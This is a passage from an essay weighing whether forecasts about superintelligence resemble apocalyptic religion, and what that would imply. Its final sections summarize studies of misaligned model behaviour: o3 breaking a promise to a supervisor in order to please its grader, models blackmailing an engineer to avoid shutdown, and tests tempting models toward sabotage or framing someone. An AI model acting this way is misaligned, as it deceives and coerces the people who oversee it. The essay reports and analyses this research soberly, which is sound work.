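Bostrom also said that transhumanism has no fixed dogmas, and his *Transhumanist Values* (2003) calls it a "loosely defined movement". But Hughes (2007), a sociologist who helped run the same association, counted its declaration and its FAQ among the movement's "creedal documents". He may not have meant much by "creedal".

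Amodei objects to religious talk about AI, whether hopeful or fearful. In 2024 he called it "dangerous to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he criticizes the fearful kind as "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. He thinks that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

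Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Amodei was striking down anyone who speaks too plainly. Mowshowitz has a point, because "quasi-religious" works much like the joke that annoyed Eden, and Amodei names neither a speaker nor a mistaken argument in that passage. Amodei does better later in the essay, where he argues that the usual case for inevitable catastrophe assumes an AI that pursues one narrow goal. He says his company's researchers find that real models are psychologically much messier, which other people can check.

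Amodei's views have been compared to religion despite his warnings. The National Catholic Reporter used his 2024 essay to illustrate the belief in a technological apocalypse that begins a new age. In his 2026 essay, he calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" and says the outcome depends partly on "our spirit and our soul". These figures of speech matter less than his belief that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", though he leaves its outcome open.

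### An ending that nobody guarantees

Yudkowsky's essay *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008) argues that humanity is not guaranteed a good ending. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Suppose the rules produced a creature that suffers forever. A just God would step in, but without one, each state of the grid simply follows from the last, and the rules contain nothing about fairness. Yudkowsky thinks our universe is like the grid without God, so humanity could die out however terrible that would be. He admits that he once believed extinction was somehow not allowed.

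Yudkowsky's hope lacks the certainty that, in Geraci's account, evolution provides in place of God. A scholar can still call it apocalyptic, but only if the term no longer requires the promise of a good ending that made ancient apocalypses consoling.

Voegelin's account holds up much better, because it never required the good outcome to be guaranteed. His gnostics believe that human action brings the change, and human action can fail. This essay makes Yudkowsky look more like one of them. If nothing in the universe ensures justice, the world is badly organized at a fairly deep level, and anyone who wants it to be fair will have to make it so. Blumenberg would have called this attitude self-assertion and approved of it.

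The open ending counts more against Voegelin's psychological claim that people became gnostics to gain certainty about history and their own place in it. Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, which offers little comfort. But a person can be unsure how history will turn out and still be quite sure that its decisive moment is near and that he has a major part in it.

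Some go further and expect ruin by default. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and they mean the title literally. Gilman, a historian who applies Voegelin to Silicon Valley, writes that "the historical logic is the same" whether the promised end is abundance or extinction, because a small caste of initiates believes it is overseeing a process that will soon deliver the last judgment. That may describe some of the executives he names, but it doesn't describe Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to stop the process.

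### Whether anyone can check the argument

Good's intelligence explosion is an argument, whereas John of Patmos reported a vision that readers can only believe or disbelieve. The philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed Good's argument in 2010 so that critics could see where to attack it. They might, for example, reject the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines, while accepting the rest of the argument.

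But a view can offer a mechanism and still fit either account. Geraci's writers had Moore's law, and Marx had a law of social development. The better reply is that people may question the mechanism, whereas Voegelin accused his system-builders of forbidding questions. Eden and his co-editors invited critics into their 2013 volume on the singularity and printed a rebuttal after each essay. Amodei asks what besides intelligence limits each kind of progress, just as a lack of planes limits what an air force gains from extra pilots. Biologists can dispute his answers about the limits in their field.

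Yudkowsky's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk is awkward for those who reject the charge of religion. He imposed it because he thought the idea could hurt readers, not to protect a premise of his own theory, but a forum member who wanted to argue about the idea may have found it hard to tell the two motives apart.

These writers also say that their estimates follow the evidence. Yudkowsky wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence when he was twenty, and in his forties he wants it stopped. Such a reversal doesn't fit Geraci's account of inevitable progress, but it is compatible with Voegelin's six traits, which don't require any particular level of confidence.

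In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares lacks evidence and that no observation could count against it. They have a stake in whether that case is right, since they run a company that works on automating jobs and mention that critics say their work will destroy the world.

A review in Lawfare offers a fairer way to judge the complaint by reducing the book's thesis to three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Researchers can keep gathering evidence on the first by measuring how often today's models deceive people, and the answer to the third will become clear as events unfold. But nobody can safely test whether a misaligned superintelligence would win, so Barnett and his colleagues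 are partly right on that point, though anyone who is sure it would lose faces the same difficulty.

### Who is saved and who has the knowledge

Yudkowsky has complained about reporters who write that singularitarians expect to enter a technological heaven while unbelievers stay behind. He had never met anyone who believed this, apart from a few admirers of selfishness who expected only the rich to make it and expected him to miss out. He thinks the reporters had decided the singularity was a cult, so the detail seemed to fit because cults believe that sort of thing. One member of his forum did report meeting a single enthusiast who thought that only contributors deserved to benefit.

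The texts support Yudkowsky here. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* draws on the wishes of all humanity, and he tested the proposal by asking what he would want if al-Qaeda's programmers were building the AI. Bostrom lists wide access to enhancement among the conditions for a good transhumanist future. The worry that people close to the AI companies will get more of the benefits is an ordinary one about money.

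This does little to answer Geraci or Voegelin, because neither says that only believers can be saved. Geraci's four elements don't include an elect, and Marx expected communism to free people who had never read him. Voegelin's gnostics are special because of what they know. Gilman makes the same complaint about the "initiates" in AI companies, and it would stand even if they shared the benefits with everyone alive. To answer it, the companies would also have to let outsiders share in the decisions.

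### Plans that leave the final state open

One answer to the objection about a fixed final state is to avoid choosing one. Yudkowsky tried this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where the AI's first set of instructions is only a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite. He also considered letting one person look at the likely result and veto it. He called this person the Last Judge, a name that reinforces the religious comparison. The Last Judge could stop the AI but could not ask it for something else.

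The proposal answers part of Voegelin's charge, because it offers a method without the perfect final state that Marx had in mind. But people would still be building the AI that remakes the world, and they could revise the plan only through that AI's interpretation of their wishes.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposes in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe. It would then hold a "long reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, has defended the same idea. The reason for waiting is that people in the past were confidently wrong about a great deal, and we probably are too.

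A long reflection would certainly be better than letting one company's engineers decide, but it mostly postpones answering the charge of religion. Ord describes the ultimate aim as a final answer to which future is best. He doesn't claim to know that answer, so he avoids the mistake Voegelin found in Marx, but he does expect history to reach a point at which people know enough to choose. He softens this by adding that they can act before they finish reflecting, as long as they are confident enough about each large step. A version with no final answer, in which people kept arguing and kept their options open much as they do in politics, would fully meet the objection.

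In practice, someone would also have to stop any impatient group that launched probes to claim the nearest thousand stars while most of humanity was still reflecting. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that a long reflection would need a world government strong enough to hold everyone back, perhaps for a very long time. That government would have some of the powers of Alexander's Gardener, and it would need them before people had agreed what to use them for.

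In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom instead starts with the outcome, a "solved world" in which technology has matured, politics has gone well and people can redesign their own bodies and minds. He asks what people would do all day. A pill could replace exercise, and a machine might even be better than a parent at bringing up a child. Much of what gives our lives purpose is useful only because something needs doing. He suggests that people would still have pleasure, rich experience, activities worth doing for themselves, self-imposed goals like those in a game, and ties to other people and to tradition.

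Bostrom imagines a world without practical problems, which is about as close to an eschaton as a secular book gets. He presents it as a thought experiment, not a prediction, so Voegelin's argument against claiming to know the end of history doesn't apply to him. He assumes the paradise in order to ask whether we would want it, a question theologians have asked about heaven. This neither answers the charge of religion nor defers it.

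### Those who accept the comparison

Religious transhumanists see no need to deny a connection with religion. Lincoln Cannon (2011), a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, agrees in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* that the singularity is not in itself a religion and that it is compatible with religious views. Mormons traditionally teach that human beings can become like God, and the association holds that science and technology are among the means God has provided for this. Even Bostrom, who keeps his distance from religion, once pointed out that the Dalai Lama had not ruled out reincarnation into a computer.

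The secularization thesis does not apply to Cannon, because he has not removed God from his beliefs and does not think that people save themselves unaided. Voegelin might still have complained that engineers were doing work that belongs to God, but Cannon is as hard a case for him as the Protestant abolitionists were. Cannon's example does not show that Yudkowsky is religious too, since an atheist can want the same medicine as a Mormon.

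Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, is a religious man who accepts the comparison but doesn't share the belief it describes. "There is something to 'the rapture of the nerds,'" he told Gilman. It seems "kind of silly" to him to say that AI will either bring heaven on earth or kill everyone, with nothing in between. He calls himself a protopian, someone who expects slow and uneven improvement that keeps producing new problems. Burning Man Live's *Kevin Kelly* (2025) places protopia between utopia and dystopia and sums it up as "iterative improvement". Kelly adds that paradise would bore him. Bostrom would answer that people could redesign boredom too.

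Kelly also argues that the singularity will always seem about to happen, because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before take-off. This is true of a curve with a fixed doubling time, which has no special point because any stretch looks like any other when rescaled. But in Good's loop, better machines would shorten the time to the next improvement. If the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the level already reached, the curve goes to infinity at a definite date. Physical limits would intervene first, but Kelly's point about exponentials doesn't rule out something unusual happening.

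Kelly's protopia has no final state, so Geraci and Voegelin would find little in it to object to. But it is still a forecast and needs a reason behind it. Step-by-step improvement works when people survive their mistakes and can correct them, as they did with exploding boilers and collapsing bridges. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be a mistake that nobody survives. Kelly could be right that it wouldn't be, but he would have to show this with arguments about the machines themselves.

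## Whether a resemblance to religion counts against a forecast

A forecast's resemblance to apocalyptic religion doesn't show that the forecast is probably false without another premise, which critics rarely state. Yet people who hear that the hope for a benevolent superintelligence resembles the Book of Revelation usually take this as a reason to doubt it. Geraci doesn't draw that conclusion, but the joke about the rapture of the nerds depends on it.

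The missing premise might concern the belief's origins, the failure of earlier predictions, or the wishes and fears of the people who hold it. Each would need its own kind of evidence, and not all of these premises would support the conclusion that the forecast is false.

### Religious origins

The crudest argument from origins goes like this:

1. The hope for a benevolent superintelligence comes from Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the age.
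2. Those ideas are false.
3. So the hope is false too.

Horton and other Christian critics can't reject a forecast because it resembles religious prophecy, since they think Revelation is true. An atheist who does so commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief only by how it arose. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) illustrates the fallacy with someone who opposes smoking bans because Nazi Germany had them. The objection fails because the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, and researchers would have found it without the Nazis. Blumenberg defended the idea of progress similarly.

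The origin of a belief still sometimes matters to whether we should trust it. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky points out that we trust a chess move from the computer Deep Blue because we know how its program searches for moves. If we learned that it picked moves at random, we would stop trusting it. So people who hope for a superintelligence can't answer a critic just by saying that the criticism commits the genetic fallacy.

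A debunking argument makes better use of origins. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, imagines a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that the author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any such planet. The book could be accurate by luck, but the reader no longer has a reason to believe it. Applied to AI, the argument would be:

1. People expect a benevolent superintelligence because they have absorbed an apocalyptic story.
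2. The story would have led them to expect one whether or not one was coming.
3. So their expectation is no evidence that one is coming, and they should give it up unless they have other grounds.

This argument is much stronger, but its conclusion is weaker. As Korman emphasizes, debunking a belief does not show that it is false. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, makes the same point with a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. It is a terrible source, but about half its answers are right. To conclude that a belief is probably false, a critic must show that its source is wrong more often than right, which Klement calls "anti-reliable". Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, consider a similarly strengthened argument against religious belief, in which the process that produces the belief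 tracks falsehood.

Klement thinks anti-reliable sources are rare, but he makes an exception for an astrologer who makes a very detailed prediction. If a story has ten independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 1 in 1,024. Kurzweil's forecast includes a date, a way of surviving death and the future of the universe, so if he had no good evidence for it, at least one detail would almost certainly be wrong. The claim that machines will one day out-think people has far fewer details that could be wrong.

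### What would show that the story produced the belief

The second premise of the debunking argument is about what people would have believed if the facts had been different, and researchers could test it. They could compare engineers who know equally much about AI but grew up in different religions, or in none, to see whether their forecasts differ by upbringing. They could also check whether forecasts change when progress speeds up or stalls, or give two groups the same argument, one in apocalyptic language and the other in the language of a technical manual, to see how much the wording alone affects people's views.

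Geraci's comparison with Japan comes closest to such a test, but it concerned how people receive robots, not what they predict. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence about fear. The researchers asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people how likely human extinction was this century, and expected the Chinese estimates to be lower. The median was 5 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China, but the difference was not statistically significant. If a Christian background made people expect extinction, the American estimates would probably have been higher. However, the samples were small, the question covered extinction from any cause, and China has apocalyptic traditions of its own.

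The histories of individual believers are hard to interpret. Yudkowsky's change of mind about building superintelligence suggests that no fixed story dictated all his views. Kurzweil has kept the same forecast date, 2045, for two decades. A critic could say that evidence doesn't change his mind, and he could answer that events have stayed on schedule.

Even a successful debunking would leave any other evidence for the forecast intact. Korman describes a teacher who finds that all 30 students on next term's roster are called Sam. That would be an enormous coincidence, but the roster is good evidence for it. Similarly, someone whose interest in superintelligence began with a childhood fascination with heaven can still check each step of Good's argument. The debunking matters much more to a newspaper reader who has no time for the argument and relies on the confidence of enthusiasts, because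 the reader should ignore that confidence if it comes from an inherited story.

People can also doubt a forecast for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. A professor might dismiss talk of superintelligence, for example, because it sounds like a cult and would embarrass him in front of colleagues.

### Failed predictions of the end

The argument from past failures doesn't depend on what caused the belief:

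1. The forecast is one of many predictions that the world is about to end or change completely.
2. Such predictions have nearly always been false.
3. So this one is probably false.

This argument is ordinary reasoning from experience, and unlike the debunking argument, its conclusion is that the forecast is probably false. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post that also considers replies, attributes a version to Ryan Briggs, who applied it to predictions of the world's end and of its total upheaval. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists more recent fears about technology: nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. Civilization is still here, and the article concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply."

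The list also shows how hard it is to count failed predictions. Nobody has tested what a full nuclear war would do, and the weapons still exist. Global warming is still under way, so it is too early to say how bad it will get. Some warnings fail to come true because people act on them. Scientists warned in the 1970s that certain chemicals would destroy the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to phase the chemicals out. Counting that warning as a false alarm would be a mistake. A failed promise of paradise can't usually be explained this way, since people who believe such a promise usually try to make it come true.

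### Climate models and AI forecasts

A critic who relies on past failed predictions has to explain why some alarming forecasts still deserve belief. An undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies attempted this in *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay posted in 2022 on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. The essay compares the predictions of climate scientists, AI researchers and some evangelical Christians, and concludes that the AI researchers are more like the evangelicals.

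The essay criticizes Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) within a century at about 10 percent from unaligned AI and 0.1 percent from climate change. The student thinks effective altruists should give climate change the higher priority.

According to the essay, anyone who predicts the end has to overcome the bad record of earlier predictions, and climate scientists have done so. It cites an assessment of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All 17 correctly projected warming, and 10 came close to the observed rate. Climate scientists also base their forecasts on an effect that people can already observe, that of greenhouse gases on temperature, and don't expect a sudden break in history.

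The essay contrasts this with two episodes in the history of AI. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British authorities that most people in the field were disappointed with what it had achieved in 25 years. In 1981 Japan launched the Fifth Generation project, which cost $850 million and ended in 1992 with weak results. The student blames the overpromising partly on the religious story that Geraci describes.

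The impressive figures for the climate models show that climate scientists can predict warming, which Ord accepts. They don't show how likely warming is to destroy civilization for good, which he puts at 0.1 percent. One reader objected that most climate scientists don't predict human extinction, at least in their official work. The student replied that these scientists are under pressure not to sound alarmist. That may be so, but then the essay is relying on what they might privately think, and the 17 models are no evidence of that.

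The two AI episodes don't fit the argument well either. The disappointed researchers Lighthill described had hoped for capable machines, and so had Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. Both cases are examples of technological hype rather than failed predictions of the end of the world. Such hype is a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but it is little help in judging what a superintelligence would do.

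Readers of the essay also pointed out errors in the other direction, citing AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol and a forecasting exercise in which AI improved on standard tests significantly faster than forecasters expected. Self-driving cars were the main exception. The student hadn't known about these cases and said they made AI risk more credible "to some degree".

The premise that AI doesn't live up to its promises was clearly out of date by late 2026, given AI's progress in mathematics and programming. The essay disputes Ord's appeal to a survey in which AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, but that estimate no longer looks far-fetched.

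Progress in AI tests only forecasts about what machines can do. A machine that proves theorems is good evidence that a superintelligence is possible, but hardly any evidence about whether one would cure us, ignore us or kill us. Nobody has a record of successful predictions about how a superintelligence would treat people, because none has ever existed.

### Choosing which predictions to count

A family that wants to know how long its new kitchen will take should ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took. Those kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the chances in a new one. The method works well for kitchens because there are many similar past cases, and the new kitchen is about as similar to them as they are to each other.

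One could class the hope for a benevolent superintelligence with predictions that a superior being will soon arrive and perfect the world, which have all failed. One could also class it with predictions that a technology will change how nearly everyone lives, which have a mixed record that includes some great successes, such as electricity. Similarly, one could class the fear of superintelligence with prophecies of doom, or with cases in which a much more capable species or empire met a weaker one, which often went badly for the weaker. Each side in the dispute can therefore pick a class that supports the answer it wanted.

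A better approach is to ask why the earlier predictions failed and whether the new one has the same fault. William Miller calculated the date of Christ's return from numbers in the Book of Daniel. Those numbers contain no information about the 1840s, so we can learn almost nothing from his failure about forecasts based on the performance of computers. The AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s failed because they underestimated how hard the remaining problems were, and their successors could easily do the same. The record of AI research is therefore much more relevant to today's forecasts than Miller's.

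A record of no successes can't show that something is impossible, because everything unprecedented has that record until it happens. But people have also predicted many unprecedented things that never happened, so the record is a reason to start with a low probability.

Another reply is that the failure of past predictions of extinction shows very little about how dangerous the world has been, because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. If humanity had faced a 50 percent chance of extinction in each of the last 20 centuries, it would have had only about one chance in a million of surviving, but any survivors would still find that every past prediction of extinction had failed.

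Others think survival is strong evidence that the risk was low. With a 1 percent chance of extinction per century, humanity would have had about an 82 percent chance of surviving all 20 centuries, and it seems natural to prefer the explanation that makes our existence likely. The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as something that could have turned out otherwise, and philosophers have not settled it. The essay accepts that such selection effects exist but argues that they matter more for nuclear war, where there have been close calls, than for AI, which was delayed by its difficulty rather than by lucky escapes.

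The reply about survivors defends only the fear of extinction. If an earlier prophet had been right about a coming age without death, people would have been alive to see it. The reply therefore can't explain why past promises of paradise failed, and a person who hopes for a machine-made paradise has to explain those failures in some other way.

### Wishful and fearful thinking

A critic can also argue from psychology that people expect paradise because they want it, or doom because they dread it, and that neither feeling is a guide to what will happen. This is another debunking argument, based on emotion rather than an inherited story. Klement classes wishful thinking with the magic eight-ball, as unreliable but not anti-reliable (systematically wrong). So even if the critic is right about the psychology, that gives no reason to believe the opposite of what people wish.

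Belief in the end of the world is common. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 participants, then surveyed 1,409 Americans. Nearly a third of them thought the world would end within their lifetime. The researchers recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, so that share depends partly on the mix of groups.

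The questionnaire measures how near people think the end of the world is, whether they think humans or a divine power will cause it, how much personal control they feel, and whether they expect it to be good or bad. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, such as economic trouble, nuclear war or unregulated AI. People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, judged the risks to be more serious. Those who expected a divine power to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures against the risks.

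Participants who viewed the end of the world positively tolerated more risk. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and think their own actions matter, can tolerate threats that distress others. This description closely fits some people who hope for a benevolent superintelligence. But the same participants were also more willing to support extreme measures, which puzzled the researchers, according to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026).

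In the survey by Billet and colleagues, Evangelicals and Muslims viewed the end of the world more positively than nonreligious participants did, and thought it was closer. Wishful thinking would produce that pattern, but so would learning from scripture that the end is near and will be good. The survey recorded beliefs at only one time, so it can't show whether people believe in the end because they want it. The researchers also say that the effects they found don't depend on whether an apocalyptic story is accurate.

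Survey answers may also overstate how firmly people believe. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024) discusses an international Ipsos poll from May 2012, in which one person in seven said the end was near and 8 percent named December 2012, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Yet hardly anyone seems to have taken out a large loan expecting never to repay it. Some people may treat such predictions more as entertainment, like a horror film, than as forecasts.

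Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3.1 percent of participants expected human extinction within 100 years. So many of the people who expect the world to end in their lifetime must have something else in mind, such as the return of Christ. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight social problems, preventing extinction came sixth on average, ahead of only transportation and car crashes. People with an overwhelming dread of extinction would probably have ranked it higher.

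These surveys cover the general public. There is less evidence about people who make AI forecasts, who may be different. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay written for a community where many people fear AI, suggests that some members carry an old personal pain that affects how they see the world. In its account, they describe their horror to each other and receive agreement that feels a little like comfort but never quite comforts them, so they describe it again more loudly. This may be true of some people, but showing that it explains the forecasts would require evidence that the most distressed people give the highest estimates even when they know the same facts as everyone else.

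A critic can attribute nearly any belief about AI to either wishful or fearful thinking, because almost everyone would like a paradise and would hate to be killed. Even someone who says that AI will be an ordinary technology may be relieved to think so. Because these explanations fit nearly every opinion, we can't use them to determine which opinions are wrong.

### A Bayesian example with invented numbers

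A critic might drop all claims about motives and say only that a forecast's resemblance to apocalyptic religion is a warning sign. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much that resemblance should count against the forecast. The numbers here are invented.

If 100 of 1,000 claims that some great upheaval is coming are true, we should give each claim a 10 percent chance before learning anything else about it. If 90 percent of the 900 false claims have an apocalyptic shape, that makes 810.

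If 80 percent of the true claims also have an apocalyptic shape, then 80 of the 890 claims with that shape are true, or about 9 percent. Learning that a claim has this shape therefore lowers its probability of being true by only one percentage point.

If only 20 percent of the true claims have the shape, then 20 of the 830 claims with the shape are true, or about 2.4 percent. The resemblance therefore lowers the claim's probability by about three quarters.

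The critic and the believer can agree that nearly all false prophecies look apocalyptic and still disagree about whether the resemblance counts against a forecast. That also depends on how often true claims of upheaval look apocalyptic. If 90 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones do, the resemblance makes a forecast no more or less likely to be true.

Nobody has a good estimate of this figure, because few people have correctly predicted a great upheaval in advance. Climate change is one of the better examples, and it attracts apocalyptic writing even though the warming is real. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* notes that scholars have described it as a secular or green eschatology. Breakthrough Journal's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* criticizes the writer Roy Scranton, who treated an outdated and extreme scenario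 as a conservative one and concluded that humanity was doomed. The student who ranked climate science above AI replied to this sort of comparison that climate change is gradual, while religious apocalypses and AI forecasts describe a single event. The distinction is fair, but it makes the figure depend on what counts as an apocalyptic shape.

If "apocalyptic" means only that a claim predicts an enormous change with a great deal at stake, practically every true claim of upheaval qualifies, so the resemblance is no evidence against a forecast. The resemblance is strong evidence if the word means a guaranteed happy ending in which death is abolished and the dead return, because very few true claims fit that description. But far fewer AI forecasts fit it. A critic can't use the loose meaning to call Amodei's forecast apocalyptic and then use the strict meaning to discount it.

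A critic who set the prior at 10 percent because so many prophecies have failed may count those failures twice by discounting the forecast again for resembling those prophecies. The resemblance also matters less once there is better evidence. A letter announcing a lottery prize looks like a fraud, and it is reasonable to assume it is one, but its style hardly matters after the recipient has called the lottery office and checked the ticket number.

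### The discount for hope and the discount for fear

The resemblance counts most against the kind of hope found in Kurzweil and Moravec. It has the strict apocalyptic shape, with a trend that guarantees the outcome and a way for people to escape death. The reply about survivors doesn't apply to it, and both men have an obvious reason to want it to be true. Many inventions have made life much better, but none has delivered anything close to this. A figure of 20 percent for true claims of this sort seems generous, so anyone who hadn't examined the technical case could reasonably lower their estimate from 10 percent to 2.4 percent or less.

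The same calculation can favor more modest hopes. With the 20 percent figure, 80 of the 100 true claims lack an apocalyptic shape, as do 90 of the 900 false ones. A claim without the shape is therefore true in 80 cases out of 170, or about 47 percent. This appears to favor Amodei, but plain prose should earn much less trust than that, because a writer who knows that readers distrust religious language can leave it out.

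The fear of extinction deserves a smaller discount. Extinction brings no last judgment, so it matches Revelation less closely than the hope does. The unbroken historical record is also weaker evidence about extinction than about paradise, and some past warnings failed only because people heeded them. A figure nearer 80 percent is easier to defend, and would leave the probability at about 9 percent.

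This argument gives less support to forecasters who say that ruin is nearly certain. They have to defend each step from a capable machine to a dead planet, and seven steps that are each 90 percent likely have less than a 50 percent chance of all happening. The same arithmetic applies to people who expect paradise, and they also need the machine to do much more than leave people alive.

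## What the readings show about AI safety research

Of the 2,182 safety papers that *Whose Safety?* counted at leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, only six were mainly about strategy or forecasting. Nearly three quarters were about how existing models work internally, how to break their safeguards, or how to train them to behave better. Geraci thought robotics research didn't need the promises of Apocalyptic AI. Whether safety research needs a story of salvation or doom depends on the kind of research.

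Suppose a laboratory lets an AI agent handle a company's email and finds that the agent hides its mistakes in 5 of 100 trials. That is a finding about an existing system. If the laboratory adds that more capable agents will hide mistakes more often, it is making a forecast. If it says that governments should spend a billion pounds on the problem before dealing with any other AI issue, it is setting a priority. A reader can accept the finding and reject the forecast and the priority. A story about the end of the world can hardly change the count, but it could influence the forecast and could easily determine the priority.

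The name "AI safety" tends to blur these differences. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that many definitions explicitly or implicitly restrict the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. Under such a definition, people who call their work AI safety take a position on priorities.

### Promises, graders and blackmail

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model can score well by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards the right things, the two kinds of model behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart:

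1. Take a saved version of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run that included no safety training.
2. Train one copy of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which claim that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
3. Train another copy on documents that claim the reverse.
4. Give both copies a programming task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and has to break the promise to finish the job.

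With an early version from the run, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 40 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty. With a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, which suggests that the model had come to care much more about the grader's wishes than about its developers'.

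Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the later model was simply better at absorbing documents. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against each other in pairs on harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence rose during training, while the balance among the others changed much less. If the model had only become better at absorbing documents, the gaps should have grown in every pair.

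Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but it did badly with the model trained to please users, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The rise during o3's training was also weaker on some tasks than on others, and the researchers make no claims about tasks they did not test.

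The result does not depend on any story about the fate of humanity. A researcher who thought superintelligence impossible could repeat the experiment and should get similar percentages. The result also matters to a bank that buys a programming assistant, because the bank wants the assistant to keep its promises when nobody is checking.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude. It used three tests, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time on average.

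Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. In the most efficient examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave careful advice. A small set of these worked as well as a set of resisted temptations 28 times its size, and the model also did better on a broader check of its conduct. The quality of the advice was crucial. The rate was 19 percent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

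The researchers suspected that Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a drama and behaved like the AIs in the science fiction in its training data. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So they trained a model on documents about the constitution and invented stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. This fits their suspicion without proving it, since nobody trained a model without any science fiction, and the researchers are unsure why the stories work. If they are right, stories about murderous machines help to produce the behaviour their writers warn about, and people who study such stories could be useful to engineers.

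Anthropic tested its own models in situations it had devised, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. The remedy is for other laboratories to repeat the work with other models and tests.

### From a broken promise to a takeover

Højmark and colleagues also forecast that reward-seeking will increase, because companies are using more reinforcement learning, guessing what the grader wants helps in many different tasks, and models are getting better at recognising their own situation. All of these reasons could be wrong, but anyone with access to the next few models can check them.

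The paper goes much further in forecasting that such a model may eventually "attempt to seize the reward process directly". Its experiment, which involved a promise and a file-editing tool, gives this forecast only weak support. Readers who grew up with films about rebellious computers may not notice how large the step is from the experiment to the forecast. A debunking argument, which traces a belief to influences like these, gives some reason to doubt the forecast but doesn't affect the 87 percent figure.

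Kutasov and colleagues are more cautious, writing that models are not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic and that they don't know whether their methods will work on stronger models. Two of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, are far more alarmed in public. According to Gilman, Hubinger has put the chance that AI kills everyone this decade above 10 percent. That estimate doesn't come from the study's experiments, and thinking it absurd is no reason to doubt that better examples lowered the blackmail rate.

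### Gebru and Torres on the origins of the field

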